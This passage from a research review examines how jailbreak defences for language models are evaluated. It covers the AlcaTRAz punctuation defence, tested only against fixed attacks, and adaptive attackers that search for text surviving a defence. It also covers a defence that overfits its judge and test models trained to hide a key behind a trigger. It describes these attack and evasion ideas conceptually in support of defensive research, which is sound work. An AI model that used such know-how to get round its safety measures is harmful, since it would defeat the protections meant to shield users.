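Beyer and colleagues also present the case for tolerating some noise. Attacks on language models take so much computing that larger test sets would exclude many academic groups, and a small set is enough to detect a large effect. Image generation also improved quickly even though its standard metrics often disagreed with human perception. This is a fair argument for using noisy tests to find promising methods, but such tests don't help much in choosing between two explanations that predict slightly different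 success rates.

### A defence that has met only old attacks

A test with a fixed list of attacks shows whether those attacks still work. Suppose a defence stops 95 of 100 known jailbreaks. The measured attack success rate is 5%, but an attacker who tries the whole list will find the five that still work and can keep using them.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inserts punctuation at certain points in a prompt before the model reads it. Over 105 generations, a search program evolved the rule for placing the punctuation. The researchers tested the rule on 33 open models with 22 kinds of attack, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (no help with the harmful request) to 10 (full compliance). The defence lowered the average score from 6.65 to 4.48 and the share of answers scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%. On short, ordinary questions, where a high score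 is good, the average fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35.

Reš and colleagues say that they used fixed attacks and claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. Such an attacker could look for text that still works once the punctuation is in place. Their results suggest that this is a real danger, because the attack that best withstood AlcaTRAz optimises its text automatically. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, count more than 50 defences published in earlier research that failed against adaptive attackers. They expect fewer tests against adaptive attackers for language model defences, because these tests need much more computing and human effort.

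The study also leaves open why AlcaTRAz works. The learned positions may matter, since Reš and colleagues believe that jailbreaks depend on precise wording that small changes can break, an assumption similar to SmoothLLM's. Any punctuation might work just as well, or the changed prompts may confuse the models, because an answer that makes no sense also scores 0. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacks a comparison with the same amount of punctuation inserted at random. Without it, the drop in the score supports all three explanations equally.

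They also used the same judge to guide the search for the rule and to score the final results, so the rule may exploit that judge's quirks. Rando and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a filter that resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through every attack the judge also misses.

### Why images were easier to test

With image classifiers, researchers could at least bound the worst-case damage from below with an attack and from above with a certificate, which proves a limit on the damage. Automated attacks were strong enough to make the lower bound informative. Researchers could also check the test itself by removing the limit on how much an attacker may change the image. The attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so a defence that still survives is a sign that something is wrong with the test.

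Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't carry over to language models, where automated attacks often fail even without any limit. Rando and colleagues add that people were still finding stronger jailbreaks by hand than automated methods could. A failed attack may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Developers also update commercial models without announcing it, so other teams may be unable to repeat a result.

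If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues consider such attacks trivial, but there is no agreed rule for excluding them.

They do consider the opposite view, that the field seems stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that newer models are often harder to attack, but attribute this to progress on average cases and see hardly any progress in the worst case.

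### Simpler targets

Both groups want part of the field to study narrower problems. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, such as whether a model can be made to use slurs, because a program can detect slurs far more reliably than harm in general. Rando and colleagues recommend formal sub-problems, similar to the small pixel changes studied in image research. One candidate is a jailbreak that can only add a short text of fixed length before the request.

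The most useful proposal may be to test attacks on a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a particular trigger. Success is easy to check because the output either contains the key or doesn't. The tester also knows that a working input exists, so if an attack finds nothing, the search has failed and the result is not evidence that the model is robust.

The main objection is that good results on simple problems may not carry over. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when the colours or the weather changed. People have got past most leading chatbots with simple rewordings, exposing weaknesses that automated attacks had missed. A test with a hidden key would be a poor guide to whether a chatbot is safe to release, but it could still be useful for comparing search methods or theories, where knowing what caused a result matters more.

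### Several changes at once

Most tests change one thing at a time, but a real message can contain a spelling mistake, concern an unfamiliar subject and include a planted instruction all at once. Kumar and Mishra call for research on such combinations. Their seven dimensions of robustness give 120 combinations of two or more, including 21 pairs, without counting different strengths of each change.

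Results from testing each change separately don't predict the effect of combining them. Suppose typos alone cause errors on 5% of questions and unfamiliar subjects alone cause errors on 8%. If the two effects were independent, both together would cause errors on $1-0.95\times0.92$, or 12.6%. The real figure could be much higher, because a model can usually work out a misspelt common word from its context but may not be able to do the same for the name of a rare drug.

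Combining changes could also help test explanations. If two changes hurt performance by removing the same shortcut, making both should be hardly worse than making one. If each removes a different cue and either cue is enough for the right answer, each change alone should do little harm, but both together should do a lot.

### From a fixed benchmark to changing use

Part of the gap Kumar and Mishra see between fixed benchmarks and real use can come from differences in the mix of inputs. Suppose a model fails on 1% of short questions and 10% of long conversations. If the benchmark is 95% short questions and 5% long conversations, the model fails on about 1.5% of it. If real use is split evenly between the two, the model fails on 5.5% of inputs.

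The safety test sets that Beyer and colleagues reviewed consist mostly of short, single messages in English. They are also public, so developers may train on them or on similar prompts, which can make their models look more robust than they are.

Better results on familiar data don't guarantee better results elsewhere. Kumar and Mishra discuss BOSS, a benchmark that pairs one familiar dataset with three unfamiliar ones for each of five tasks. The relation between the two scores varied with the task and model size, and was sometimes V-shaped, so scores on unfamiliar data could fall as scores on familiar data rose. Kumar and Mishra recommend tests that generate new cases as they run and automated attackers that keep adapting. Such tests would reduce the problem of leaked questions, but results from different months would be harder to compare unless testers also kept a fixed set.

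### What a test between two theories needs

Attack success rate is a poor test of a theory because many causes can lower it. A better test starts by changing the model in a way that should produce clearly different results under each theory.

One explanation of jailbreaks is that safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer. Another is that refusal depends on something besides whether the model recognises a request as harmful. To compare them, a team could train a model to withhold a harmless code word and then make two altered versions. It would train the first to return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply, and in the second it would strengthen the connection between refusal and the model's internal signal that someone is asking for the code word. If the first words are the main weakness, the first version should resist many kinds of attack, and strengthening the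 connection should add little. If the main weakness is a weak connection between recognition and refusal, strengthening it should help more against attacks that the model recognises but doesn't refuse. A third version with both changes would show whether the two explanations describe the same weakness.

The team would have to attack every version separately with the same budget, because attacks optimised only on the original model would make the altered versions look more robust than they are. The team would also need to confirm that each kind of training changed what it was supposed to, and that the model still answered ordinary questions.

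Such a test needs fewer requests when the theories predict very different success rates. If one theory predicts 40% and the other 20%, about 80 requests per version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A five-point difference near 50% would require about 1,560 requests per version for the same chance. The team would then have to repeat the test on ordinary safety training, because a model may refuse to reveal a code word differently from how it refuses to help with a weapon.
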